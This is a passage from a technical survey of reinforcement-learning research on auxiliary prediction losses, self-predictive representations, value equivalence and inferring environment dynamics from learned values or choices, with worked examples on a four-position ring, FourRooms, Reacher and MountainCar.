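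The search selected for score, and the winning loss is only partly a model of the dynamics. It takes the encoded state $s_{t+1}$ and the actions $a_{t+1}$, $a_{t+2}$ and $a_{t+3}$, and predicts the encoded states $s_{t+2}$ and $s_{t+3}$ and the rewards $r_t$ and $r_{t+1}$. Most of these are predictions of what the actions will lead to. But the agent received $r_t$ before it reached $s_{t+1}$, and it chooses $a_{t+3}$ only after reaching $s_{t+3}$, so $a_{t+3}$ can help predict $s_{t+3}$ only because the agent tends to choose certain actions in certain states.

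The loss worked well on tasks that were not part of the search. After 100,000 steps of balancing a pole on a cart from images, the agent scored 815 out of 1,000, compared with CURL's 582. When the input was a list of joint positions and speeds instead of an image, the loss beat all the baselines in 12 of 18 cases. A second search, on tasks with this kind of input, found a loss that beat them all in 16 of the 18.

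The search also produced many losses with known scores. The table shows the difference in average score between losses that include a pattern and losses that don't. Bold marks differences with a p-value below 0.05.

| Task (input) | State and action → next state | State and action → reward | Two successive states → action | State → itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Run (image) | +1 | **−31** | **−76** | **+42** |
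| Reacher-Easy (image) | **+28** | **+38** | +3 | **+71** |
| Walker-Walk (image) | +22 | −8 | **+30** | +14 |
| Cheetah-Run (vector) | **+94** | **−33** | **−109** | **−50** |
| Hopper-Hop (vector) | **+16** | **−11** | **−32** | **−26** |
| Quadruped-Run (vector) | −28 | **−114** | **−105** | **−82** |

Predicting the next state was the only one of these patterns that never significantly lowered scores. Losses with more states in the target than in the source also scored higher on all six tasks, significantly on five, which agrees with SPR's results on predicting several steps ahead. Reward prediction, which UNREAL also used, significantly lowered scores on four tasks. Matching a state to itself helped only with images, where augmentation makes the two copies differ. The search ran each candidate only once, and most losses contained several patterns, so these differences suggest what helps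 but don't isolate the effect of any one pattern.

### Model-free agents with model-based targets

Model-based agents learn to predict the next state and use those predictions to plan or generate imagined experience. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the main benefit comes from the representation learned by making these predictions. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to make such predictions but never plans with them. Three losses train its encoder to predict the next reward, the next state's representation, and whether the episode will end. The value function and policy use the resulting features, but their gradients don't reach the encoder. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a weight of 1 for the loss on the next representation and 0.1 for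 the loss on reward.

The reasoning behind MR.Q starts from a linear case. Suppose a single feature $z$ describes the situation, the reward is $2z$, and the next value of the feature is $0.5z$ on average. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted predicted rewards add up to $2z(1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \dots)$, or about $3.64z$. Temporal-difference learning settles at the weight $w$ that satisfies $w = 2 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times w$, which is also about 3.64. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in general for linear predictions. They also bound the error in the value in terms of the errors in predicting rewards and features, although the bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) starts from the same linear analysis.

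The proof shows that an accurate model implies an accurate value function, but value equivalence means that an accurate value function does not imply an accurate model. MR.Q also departs from the theory, and a version that kept the linear value function and the theoretical targets failed badly on all four benchmarks.

MR.Q used the same hyperparameters in all 118 environments. It had the best average scores on simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, with either images or joint positions as input. On a separate benchmark of five walking and running tasks, it scored slightly below a specialised agent. On Atari, it scored below DreamerV3, a model-based agent with 40 times as many parameters.

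The more informative test removed the three prediction losses and let the value function train the encoder. Scores fell on every benchmark. The drop was 0.78 on Atari's human-normalised scale. On the control tasks, where the maximum score is 1, it was 0.19 with joint positions but only 0.07 with images. This is strong evidence that the losses improve performance. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting the next representation, because the test also removed reward and termination prediction.

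Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MR.Q on many tasks at once, with a written instruction for each. It matched or beat Newt, an agent that plans with a learned world model, in all ten groups of tasks. But a much simpler agent with no encoder and no prediction loss also matched or beat Newt in the four groups where they tested it, so beating Newt is weak evidence that MR.Q's learned representations help. MR.Q did better than the simple agent in three of those groups and about as well in the fourth, but the two agents differ in their networks as well as their losses.

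In a cleaner experiment, Obando-Ceron and colleagues added predictive representations to PPO, a standard agent that learns only from reward, and tested it on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a humanoid. The predictions improved scores at all four network sizes. Without them, enlarging the network helped little or not at all, and on the cheetah it sometimes lowered scores.

In *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that reducing MR.Q's loss, the distance between the predicted and actual next representations, need not increase the mutual information between them. For example, halving every activation cuts the squared distance to a quarter but adds no information. Their agent, DR.Q, therefore adds a term that directly increases mutual information, the quantity that InfoNCE bounds, combining the aims of the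 contrastive and self-predictive losses. DR.Q generally matched or beat MR.Q across 73 control tasks. The researchers also changed which past experiences the agent trains on most often, so the overall scores don't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Predicting what teammates will do

The largest effects come from a setting where each agent sees very little. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained teams whose members see only their surroundings and can send each other messages. Each agent has a recurrent memory with extra heads that predict every team member's movements and future rewards.

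In one game, five agents search a 12-by-12 grid with obstacles for a stationary target, and the game ends after 40 steps if they haven't all reached it. In the other, three simulated footballers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper.

| Training | Average steps in the search game | Football success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 22.2 | 83.6% |
| Movement only | 24.5 | 73.0% |
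| Reward only | 36.9 | 19.1% |
| Neither | 39.4 | 8.4% |

Teams without the predictions averaged 39.4 steps, so they usually ran out of time. Predicting movement accounts for most of the improvement, but across training, performance correlated more closely with the accuracy of the reward predictions (0.55) than with that of the movement predictions (0.41). Huang and colleagues explain that predicting teammates' rewards is close to what the value head already does, so the two improve together and the extra loss adds little. An auxiliary prediction can therefore become more accurate as an agent improves without causing much of the improvement.

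Unlike agents trained with CPC or SPR, these agents also learned from information missing from their own observations. During training, a central controller that could see everything supplied the correct answers for their predictions, including the movements of teammates outside an agent's view. This extra information may be why the gains are so large. A probe would almost certainly find teammates' movements in these agents' memories, because the agents were trained to predict them. The ablation compares only performance, so it doesn't show how much of this information the teams trained on reward alone had encoded.

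## Proofs about what prediction losses put into a representation

Prediction losses often improve an agent's scores, but the scores don't show what those losses put into its hidden layers. Researchers can work this out exactly for very simple networks. Most of the proofs concern the self-predictive loss, the kind SPR uses. It isn't obvious why this loss works, because its targets come entirely from the network, so an encoder can reach zero error by giving every state the same output. Value learning doesn't have this problem, because each of its targets includes a real reward.

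### Why the features stay different

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model just large enough to show the problem. The agent follows a fixed policy in an environment with a finite number of states. The encoder is a table $\Phi$ with a row of $k$ numbers, $\phi(s)$, for each state, and each column of the table is a feature. The predictor is a $k$-by-$k$ matrix $F$ that turns the present row into a guess at the next one. With sg marking a stop-gradient, the loss is

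$$L(\Phi,F)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi(s)F-\mathrm{sg}[\phi(s')]\big\|^2.$$

The proof needs the stop-gradient, and it needs the predictor to learn so much faster than the encoder that $F$ is always the best predictor for the current features. The errors of a best least-squares predictor are uncorrelated with the features it uses, since otherwise a small change to $F$ would reduce them further. The encoder's update is a combination of those same errors, so it is at right angles to every existing feature:

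$$\Phi^\top\dot\Phi=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big)=0.$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ gives the length of each feature and how much each pair overlaps. Because it never changes, the features can rotate but can't shrink to nothing or merge. Without the stop-gradient, the encoder could also lower the error by moving the targets, and this argument would fail.

Tang and colleagues checked this on randomly generated environments with two features. When they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor, the features began to line up. The result is exact only for infinitely small learning steps. With ordinary step sizes, the features partly collapsed even when both conditions held.

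Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (*Bridging State and History Representations*, 2024) extended the proof to predictors that take actions as input and to encoders that read a stretch of recent history. They also tested larger networks on simulated walking bodies. The representation had 50 numbers, all independent at the start. When gradients could flow through the target, both the number of independent directions and the agent's returns fell sharply. Stop-gradients reduced both problems. In 20 grid-world tasks, though, a target encoder that slowly followed the main one preserved the independent directions, while a current copy of the main encoder with a stop-gradient lost some of them. The theory treats these two targets alike, so it doesn't explain the difference.

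### Which features the loss prefers

Random features also differ from one another, so avoiding collapse doesn't show that the encoder has learned anything. To show that it has, Tang and colleagues relate the features to the transition matrix $T$, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the policy. An eigenvector of $T$ assigns each state a number such that the expected number after one step is the present number times a constant, the eigenvalue. A feature with an eigenvalue near 1 changes slowly, and one with an eigenvalue near −1 flips sign at almost every step. If the eigenvalue is 0, the feature's expected next value is 0 whatever its present value.

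The result needs three more assumptions. The features start at right angles with length 1, every state is equally common in the data, and $T$ is symmetric, which means that the agent is as likely to step from A to B as from B to A. Learning then never lowers the quantity

$$f(\Phi)=\mathrm{Tr}\big[(\Phi^\top T\Phi)^\top(\Phi^\top T\Phi)\big].$$

If the features are eigenvectors, $f$ is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. It is largest when the features span the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Self-prediction therefore moves the encoder towards the features that are easiest to predict from themselves. Predicting $n$ steps ahead replaces $T$ with $T^n$, which widens the relative gaps between eigenvalues. Over five steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 becomes 0.59, while one of 0.5 becomes 0.03.

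### A random walk on a ring

Suppose an agent on a ring of four positions, numbered 0 to 3, moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. The transition matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvectors are easy to list.

| Feature | Value at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Even or odd | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 |
| 0 versus 2 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 |
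| 1 versus 3 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 |

The squared eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so $f$ is largest when a two-feature encoder keeps the constant and the even-or-odd feature. Positions 0 and 2 then have the same representation, and so do 1 and 3. A probe could always predict correctly whether the position is even or odd, but it would predict the exact position correctly only half the time. Guessing is right a quarter of the time, so by Allchin's measure the probe closes a third of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy.

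Yet these two features are enough to reconstruct the random walk exactly. The probability of moving from one position to another is the product of their constant-feature values minus the product of their even-or-odd values, all divided by 4. For positions 0 and 1 this gives (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, and for positions 0 and 2 it gives (1 − 1)/4 = 0, both correct. The constant feature contains no information about position, but without it the formula would give 1/4 and −1/4, which can't both be probabilities. *R2R2* (2026) argues more generally that a self-predictive encoder has to preserve the constant feature to capture the global dynamics.

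So an encoder can discard part of the information about the agent's position and still support a perfect model of the average next step. Part of that model is in the predictor, which represents the rule that even positions lead to odd ones as a single −1. A probe on the hidden layer would find only the current parity.

Learning doesn't always reach the best features. For example, an encoder might have one feature that is 1 at even positions and 0 at odd ones. Whenever the feature is 1, its next value is 0, so the best multiplier is 0. The encoder's gradient is multiplied by that 0, so learning stops, even though the constant feature or the even-or-odd feature would give a higher $f$. Tang and colleagues found similar points where learning stops in a two-state example.

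Symmetry is the least realistic assumption. It fails when an agent always walks clockwise, falls off a ledge or eats a piece of fruit. In simulations with non-symmetric matrices, $f$ usually still rose a long way, though not steadily. Tang and colleagues also built a three-state environment where $f$ hardly rose. States 1 and 2 lead to the same places, while the agent reaches states 2 and 3 from the same places, and a single set of features can't reflect both groupings. They addressed this by learning a second representation that predicts backwards in time. On 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, an agent with both representations did about as well overall as one with forward prediction alone.

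Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, replaced the symmetry condition with the requirement that all the eigenvalues are real and positive and the eigenvectors span the whole space. Under this condition, any set of features other than the leading eigenvectors is unstable, meaning a small disturbance is enough to move the encoder away from it. The result doesn't cover the ring, which has an eigenvalue of −1.

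### Adding the action to the prediction

The matrix $T$ averages over the agent's actions, so the agent can't learn what a particular action does from even a perfect model of $T$. SPR and most practical methods give the predictor the action. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how this changes which features the loss favours. They assume that the policy chooses all actions equally often, that each action's transition matrix is symmetric, and that all these matrices have the same eigenvectors. A feature then has one eigenvalue per action. Prediction without actions ranks features by the square of the average eigenvalue, while prediction with actions ranks them by the average of the squares. The difference is the variance of the eigenvalue across actions, so conditioning on actions favours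 features that different actions change in different ways.

The ring can illustrate this if we draw it as a square. One action moves the agent horizontally to the next corner, and the other moves it vertically. Choosing between them at random gives the same walk as before. Now suppose each move fails a tenth of the time and leaves the agent where it was.

| Feature | Eigenvalue, horizontal move | Eigenvalue, vertical move | Square of the average | Average of the squares |
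|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left or right | −0.8 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Top or bottom | 1 | −0.8 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Even or odd | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Without actions, a two-feature encoder still keeps the constant and even-or-odd. With actions, even-or-odd ranks last because both moves affect it in the same way, so the encoder keeps left-or-right or top-or-bottom instead. It still can't identify all four corners, but it now keeps information about the effects of actions.

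Under the same assumptions, Khetarpal and colleagues prove that the loss with actions amounts to fitting the best compressed model of each action's transition matrix:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \min_{F_a}\big\|T_a-\Phi F_a\Phi^\top\big\|.$$

This result comes the closest of these to showing that an agent can learn how its world works from a prediction loss. However, the model is only as detailed as $k$ features allow, and the matrices $F_a$ are part of the predictor.

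Conditioning the encoder on actions brought modest practical gains. In random environments with ten states and four features, the two kinds of encoder estimated state values about equally well, with errors of 6.48 with actions and 6.32 without. Conditioning on actions helped more with estimating how much better one action is than the policy's average, cutting the error from 0.76 to 0.61. With neural networks, it improved performance in three of four grid-world tasks and two of three classic control tasks, and made no clear difference in the other two.

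### Random cumulants keep different facts

General value functions with random cumulants train an encoder in another way. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* analyses the limit of infinitely many prediction heads, each with its own random cumulant and with random weights that stay fixed. The features then settle at

$$\Phi_\infty=(I-\gamma T)^{-1}Z,$$

where $Z$ is a table of random numbers. Each feature is therefore the value function of a random reward, and the features don't collapse even if the task itself never gives any reward.

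The inverse matrix multiplies each eigenvector by $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. On the original ring with $\gamma=0.9$, the multipliers are 10 for the constant, 1 for the two features that separate opposite positions, and 0.53 for even-or-odd. Random cumulants therefore give the least weight to the feature that self-prediction keeps, because a signal that flips at every step mostly cancels out in a discounted sum. Random cumulants also separate all four positions. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that random rewards and self-prediction could produce very similar features, which is plausible when all the eigenvalues are positive but not on this ring. A probe can thus find quite different facts in representations trained on the same walk with different prediction losses.

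The same analysis shows that temporal-difference learning can learn some of the dynamics with no auxiliary loss and no reward. If rewards are zero and the agent keeps a table of values, the part of its estimates along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$. On the ring, the constant eigenvector shrinks slowest, at 0.1, and the even-or-odd eigenvector fastest, at 1.9, so the pattern of the remaining error depends on the transitions. An agent that learns from complete returns shrinks every part at the same rate and learns nothing about the transitions in the process. The guarantee no longer holds when the agent must also learn an encoder, because the agent can set the value head's weights close to zero and stop the features from changing.

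Fixed head weights are a strong assumption. In a grid world with four rooms, the heads all predicted the same value function, and their weights were trained along with the features. One feature first resembled a smooth eigenvector, as the theory predicts, but later resembled the most jagged one, which has the most negative eigenvalue.

In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) combine self-prediction with general value functions. Their network predicts the discounted sum of its own future features under many policies, so the features serve as cumulants. Temporal-difference updates let the network learn about policies other than those that produced its recorded data. For a linear version, they prove that the features don't collapse from a suitable initialization and that they capture a compressed model of where each policy leads in the long run. The practical algorithm adds a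 penalty that keeps the features independent, so its success on 65 control tasks doesn't test whether the proof against collapse carries over to deep networks.

### What an encoder of histories must keep

An agent with partial observations has to encode its history rather than a state. Ni and colleagues compare what different training goals require of such an encoder if the agent achieves them perfectly:

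- To predict optimal action values, the encoder may merge any two histories with the same values.
- A self-predictive encoder must also make the expected reward and the probabilities of the next representation computable from the present representation and action.
- An observation-predictive encoder must do the same for the reward and the next observation, and must be able to update itself from each new observation.

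They prove that any encoder on this list also meets the requirements above it, but not necessarily those below.

Suppose two rooms have one exit each and $\gamma=0.9$. Leaving room A gives no reward but leads to a state with a value of 10. Leaving room B gives a reward of 9 and leads to a state with a value of 0. Both rooms have a value of 9, so an encoder trained only to predict values may merge them, but a self-predictive encoder can't because the rewards differ.

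Ni and colleagues also prove that the agent doesn't need a separate loss for predicting reward. If its action values are optimal and it can predict its next representation, the expected reward is the current value minus the discounted value of what comes next. That gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for room A and 9 − 0 = 9 for room B. But predicting the next representation guarantees little without the value loss, because an encoder that gives every input the same representation makes the prediction trivial.

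Even a perfect self-predictive encoder can ignore a television in the maze that never affects the reward, while an observation-predictive encoder has to track what it shows. In practice, most losses require less than the definition of self-prediction does. With a squared error in a random environment, the predictor learns only the average next representation, not its full distribution. If the next feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the best prediction is 0, a value that never occurs.

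Observation-predictive encoders are close to what *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* calls belief states.

That 2025 paper defines a belief state as a summary of the past that is as useful for predicting the future as the whole past. Its method trains transformers towards belief states by having them predict their own next hidden state.

### Distractions that are easy to predict

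Voelcker and colleagues model a distraction as a second process that runs alongside the task without affecting it or the reward. The eigenvalues of the combined process are the products of the eigenvalues of the two parts. Suppose the agent's room has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and a cloud drifting slowly across the background has eigenvalues 1 and 0.95. The products are 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.76, so a two-feature encoder trained only on self-prediction tends to learn the constant feature and the cloud. If the background flickers at random instead, its second eigenvalue is 0, and the encoder tends to learn the constant feature and the room.

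Two later papers describe the same preference in other settings. *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) studies linear encoders of a system coupled to its surroundings, and proves that the best self-predicting encoder always encodes some of the surroundings too. In one case, an encoder that tracked only the system did worse by a factor of 2.35. *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2025) considers data from several regimes that never mix, such as separate mazes. A feature that marks the regime never changes and so has an eigenvalue of 1, which would explain why self-predictive networks often group their inputs by regime.

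Predicting the next observation has a different weakness because the features it learns depend on what the states look like. Voelcker and colleagues show that if each state has its own separate input, this loss finds the leading singular vectors of $T$, which are the best compressed features when nothing is known about the reward. But if a distraction fills most of the screen, it also accounts for most of the squared error. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the observations changes the features that observation prediction learns, but not the possible end points of self-prediction and temporal-difference learning. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that observation prediction is better when it alone trains the encoder, and self-prediction is better alongside a value loss.

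Ni and colleagues tested distractions by appending 16 to 256 random numbers to the observations of agents controlling simulated walking bodies. As the noise increased, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than self-predictive ones, which fits the theory. Agents with no prediction loss did worst, which surprised Ni and colleagues because nothing required those agents to model the noise. But independent noise is the easy case for self-prediction, and the experiment included nothing like the slow cloud.

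### Nonlinear networks, changing policies and reward

In most of these proofs, the encoder is a table or a linear map rather than a deep network. Stronger results show that latent prediction recovers the environment's true hidden factors up to a linear transformation. But these results assume reversible transitions with Gaussian noise, as *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) notes, and few games or robots meet those assumptions.

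The proofs also assume a fixed policy, but a learning agent's policy keeps changing. If the agent on the ring starts moving clockwise nine times out of ten, the matrix is no longer symmetric, and its two zero eigenvalues become 0.8$i$ and −0.8$i$. Conditioning on actions should make the encoder less dependent on the policy, and Khetarpal and colleagues found it much more robust to policy changes in their small environments.

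The largest omission from these proofs is reward. Suppose the agent on the original ring earns a reward of 1 for each step it starts at position 0, with $\gamma=0.9$. Position 0 is then worth 3.13 and position 2 is worth 2.13, but an encoder that keeps only the constant and even-or-odd has to give both the same value, at best 2.63. The value loss therefore pushes the encoder to separate two positions that self-prediction would merge. Ni and colleagues say they have no convergence proof for training on both losses at once. Voelcker and colleagues analyse the combination for linear networks and a fixed policy, but their predictions only partly matched their results with neural networks on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

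## Proofs about what value learning reveals of the dynamics

The proofs about self-prediction mostly leave out reward. Other researchers have started from reward. They assume that an agent has learned accurate values or reliably makes good choices, then work out how much of the environment's dynamics an outside observer could infer from those values or choices alone.

### Why one reward leaves the dynamics open

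In a maze where moves always succeed and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the optimal value of a cell is $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ is the cell's distance from the goal in steps. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* to show that values can omit information about the dynamics. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every cell three steps from the goal has value 0.73, whichever corridor it is in. An observer who knows the agent's values can tell whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several equally distant cells it leads to. This is a simple case of value equivalence, in which different dynamics produce the same values.

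The same thing happens when moves are uncertain. Suppose an action leads to state A, B or C, arriving in B or C earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0, so only the next reward counts. If the probabilities of A, B and C are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the action's value is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The value is also 0.8 if the probabilities are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The value determines the probability of A, since the three probabilities must add up to 1, but not how the remaining 0.8 is split between B and C.

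The agent now has three general value functions, each with an indicator cumulant that is 1 on arrival in one particular state and 0 otherwise. In the first case, their values for this action are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which are the transition probabilities.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formally defined value equivalence in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They define a model as a set of rewards and transition probabilities. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if, for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets, both models give the same expected $r + \gamma v(s')$ under $\pi$ from every state.

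Grimm and colleagues regard this freedom as useful because an agent that plans with a small network can ignore details that don't affect its plans. They argue that this principle underlies the success of MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models learned this way can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity. But the freedom is a problem for anyone hoping to find the dynamics inside an agent.

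The problem shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, if the policies are varied enough to cover all four actions, Grimm and colleagues' bound on how many numbers in the transition table remain free is $400 - 40k$, where $k$ counts the functions that are not weighted sums of one another. With ten such functions, only the true table is left. With two independent policies, the bound never falls below 200, however many functions are added. A designer can choose any functions, but an agent trained on one reward has only that reward's value functions, which may be too similar to identify the true table.

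### Solving for the dynamics

Letcher and colleagues study agents trained on many goals, each with its own reward function, so every goal gives the agent another GVF. For goal $g$, let $M_g(s') = r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')$ be the total worth of arriving in state $s'$. The value of an action is the average worth of the states it might lead to:

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,M_g(s').$$

If the observer knows the agent's values, its policy, the discount factor and the reward functions, the transition probabilities are the only unknowns. Each goal gives one linear equation, and together these equations form a linear system, $MP = Q$, for each state and action.

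Q-learning, the standard way to learn action values, adjusts the values until they fit the environment. Letcher and colleagues turn this around. Their method, P-learning, keeps the values fixed and adjusts a guess at the dynamics until it fits them:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha M^\top (MP - Q).$$

In the example with a single reward for B and C, $M$ is the row (0, 1, 1) and $Q$ is 0.8. An initial guess of one third for each state implies a value of 0.67, which is too low. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one update raises the probabilities of B and C to 0.4 each. The implied value is then 0.8, so learning stops at (0.33, 0.4, 0.4), which adds up to more than 1. A variant that forces the guess back to valid probabilities after each update settles at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), but the even split between B and C still comes from the initial guess. With the three indicator cumulants, P-learning reaches (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)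 from any starting point.

Letcher and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. P-learning finds the solution closest to its initial guess, and the guess no longer affects the result once the goals provide as many independent equations as there are states. In large or continuous environments, a neural network replaces the table $P$. Training it requires no new transitions from the environment, because the network generates the next states itself.

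### How many rewards are enough

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single state, so the action's value equals the worth of arriving there, and the observer only has to find the state whose worth matches. If the environment is also finite, one reward function is enough, provided no two states are worth the same. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost every reward function meets this condition, meaning that one drawn at random from a continuous range does so with probability 1. The maze with a reward only at the goal is an exception, because cells equally far from the goal are tied. Adding a little random noise to every cell's reward breaks the ties.

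The values also have to be accurate. Letcher and colleagues' guarantee for a single reward requires every value error to be smaller than $\Delta / (2(1+\gamma m))$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in worth between two states and $m$ is the number of actions. If 1,000 states have worths between 0 and 1, the smallest gap is at most about 0.001, so with four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$ the errors would have to be below about 0.0001. Few deep networks learn values that precisely, so the guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest in large environments.

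Environments with random outcomes need more rewards:

| Finite environment | Rewards that suffice |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| Up to $N$ possible next states per action, and the observer knows which | $N-1$ |
| Up to $N$ possible next states per action, and the observer doesn't know which | $2N-1$ |
| Any next state possible | As many as there are states |

All four rows hold for almost every choice of reward functions. In the last row, rewards that span the state space, such as one indicator per state, also work, again with rare exceptions. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which indicator rewards fail only when the discount factor $\gamma$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{2}$.

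### Policies and horizons can't replace cumulants

Horde's predictions can differ in policy and time horizon as well as in cumulant. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any number of states four or more, there are environments whose dynamics cannot be determined from a single reward, even if the observer knows that reward's exact action values under every policy and discount factor.

Different transition probabilities can produce the same values, as a small example shows. From state 1, an action leads to state 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The agent then stays there forever and collects a reward of 0, 1 or 2 per step, respectively. Its average reward is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1 per step. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is also 1. Changing the discount factor scales both expected totals equally, and changing the policy makes no difference once the agent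 is stuck.

This result does not apply to Horde, because its designers let the cumulant vary too. The nexting robot had 540 cumulants, counting sensors and features. The proof also assumes that the discount factor is the same in every state, whereas Horde's termination function can depend on the state. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 but the prediction stops on arrival in state 3. Arriving in states 2, 3 and 4 is then worth 0, 1 and 20, so the action's value is 6.4 with the first set of probabilities and 4.6 with the second. Changing the stopping rule can therefore distinguish the two sets of probabilities, as changing the cumulant can.

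Nexting has a different weakness, because all its predictions are state values under one policy. Solving the same equations with state values instead of action values gives only the transition probabilities averaged over that policy's actions, not the probabilities for each action.

For auxiliary losses, the theorem suggests that the variety of cumulants matters most. UNREAL's 400 pixel-change cumulants should narrow down the possible dynamics far more than the game score alone, if the agent learns to predict them accurately.

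### Reacher, MountainCar and FourRooms

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned to bring the arm's fingertip close to four target points and received a reward only on arrival. The theorem for this kind of reward in continuous environments requires infinitely many goals, so its guarantee does not apply to this experiment.

The agent's values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the dynamics that P-learning extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. This is probably because P-learning depends on how well the values of successive states fit together, and small misfits at each step can add up to a large value error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a misfit of 0.001 per step can produce a value error of 0.1.

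Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were nearly optimal for three goals the agent had never trained on, including reaching particular joint speeds, even though all the original rewards depended only on position.

Two features of the set-up make learning from four goals look more impressive than it is. The network that P-learning trains predicts the change in the arm's state, and it initially predicts almost no change, which is a good first guess because the arm moves only a little at each step. The agent also trained with hindsight experience replay, which normally relabels past attempts as if the place the arm reached had been the goal, so the value network probably learned about many more than four goals.

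Letcher and colleagues trained value networks of 42 sizes and decoded them all the same way. Networks that earned more reward gave more accurate dynamics, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This is good evidence that the accuracy comes largely from the agent's values rather than from the initial guess. It doesn't show that better knowledge of the dynamics caused the higher returns, since a larger network could improve both.

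In MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, one agent trained on four target positions and another on four target speeds. The models extracted from the two agents had errors of 0.0067 and 0.0072, and were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But the two models also share most of their errors, and there is no obvious reason why agents that learned from different rewards would make the same ones. The shared errors may come from the decoding network, which had the same design and training in both cases.

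FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells, allows a closer comparison with the theorems. Letcher and colleagues tested three versions:

- With deterministic moves, one goal was enough to recover the dynamics exactly. They had added random noise to the reward to break ties, as the theorem suggests.
- With wind that turned half of the moves sideways, four goals gave policies within about 1% of optimal. Here the decoder was told that each move ends in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, which leaves 5 unknowns per action instead of 68.
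- With four cells that teleport the agent to a random place in the opposite room, 20 goals gave policies within about 0.1% of optimal, although the theorem asks for 68.

The policy scores in the teleporting version are a lenient test of the model. In one of the two test tasks, entering any teleporting cell ends the episode with no reward, so a good policy avoids those cells, and finding one doesn't require knowing where they lead.

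Letcher and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover partial observations or agents that don't learn action values, such as A3C and PPO. They add that in continuous environments with random outcomes, their proofs apply only if the agent follows the same policy for every goal, and that they have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments.

### Inferring the dynamics from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses only an agent's choices, not its values. The agent is given goals made up of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. It counts as competent if, for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment is finite and fully visible, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

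They infer each transition probability by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose they want to know the probability $p$ that pressing a button in one room takes the agent to the room next door. They give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- start with action $a$, then press the button 20 times and end up next door at most $k$ times
- start with action $b$, then press the button 20 times and end up next door more than $k$ times

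The agent can't influence where each press takes it, so its first action shows which outcome is more likely. If $p$ is 0.3, the chance of at most 5 successes is 0.42 and the chance of at most 6 is 0.61. A perfect agent therefore switches from $b$ to $a$ when $k$ rises from 5 to 6, which suggests that $p$ is about 6/20.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

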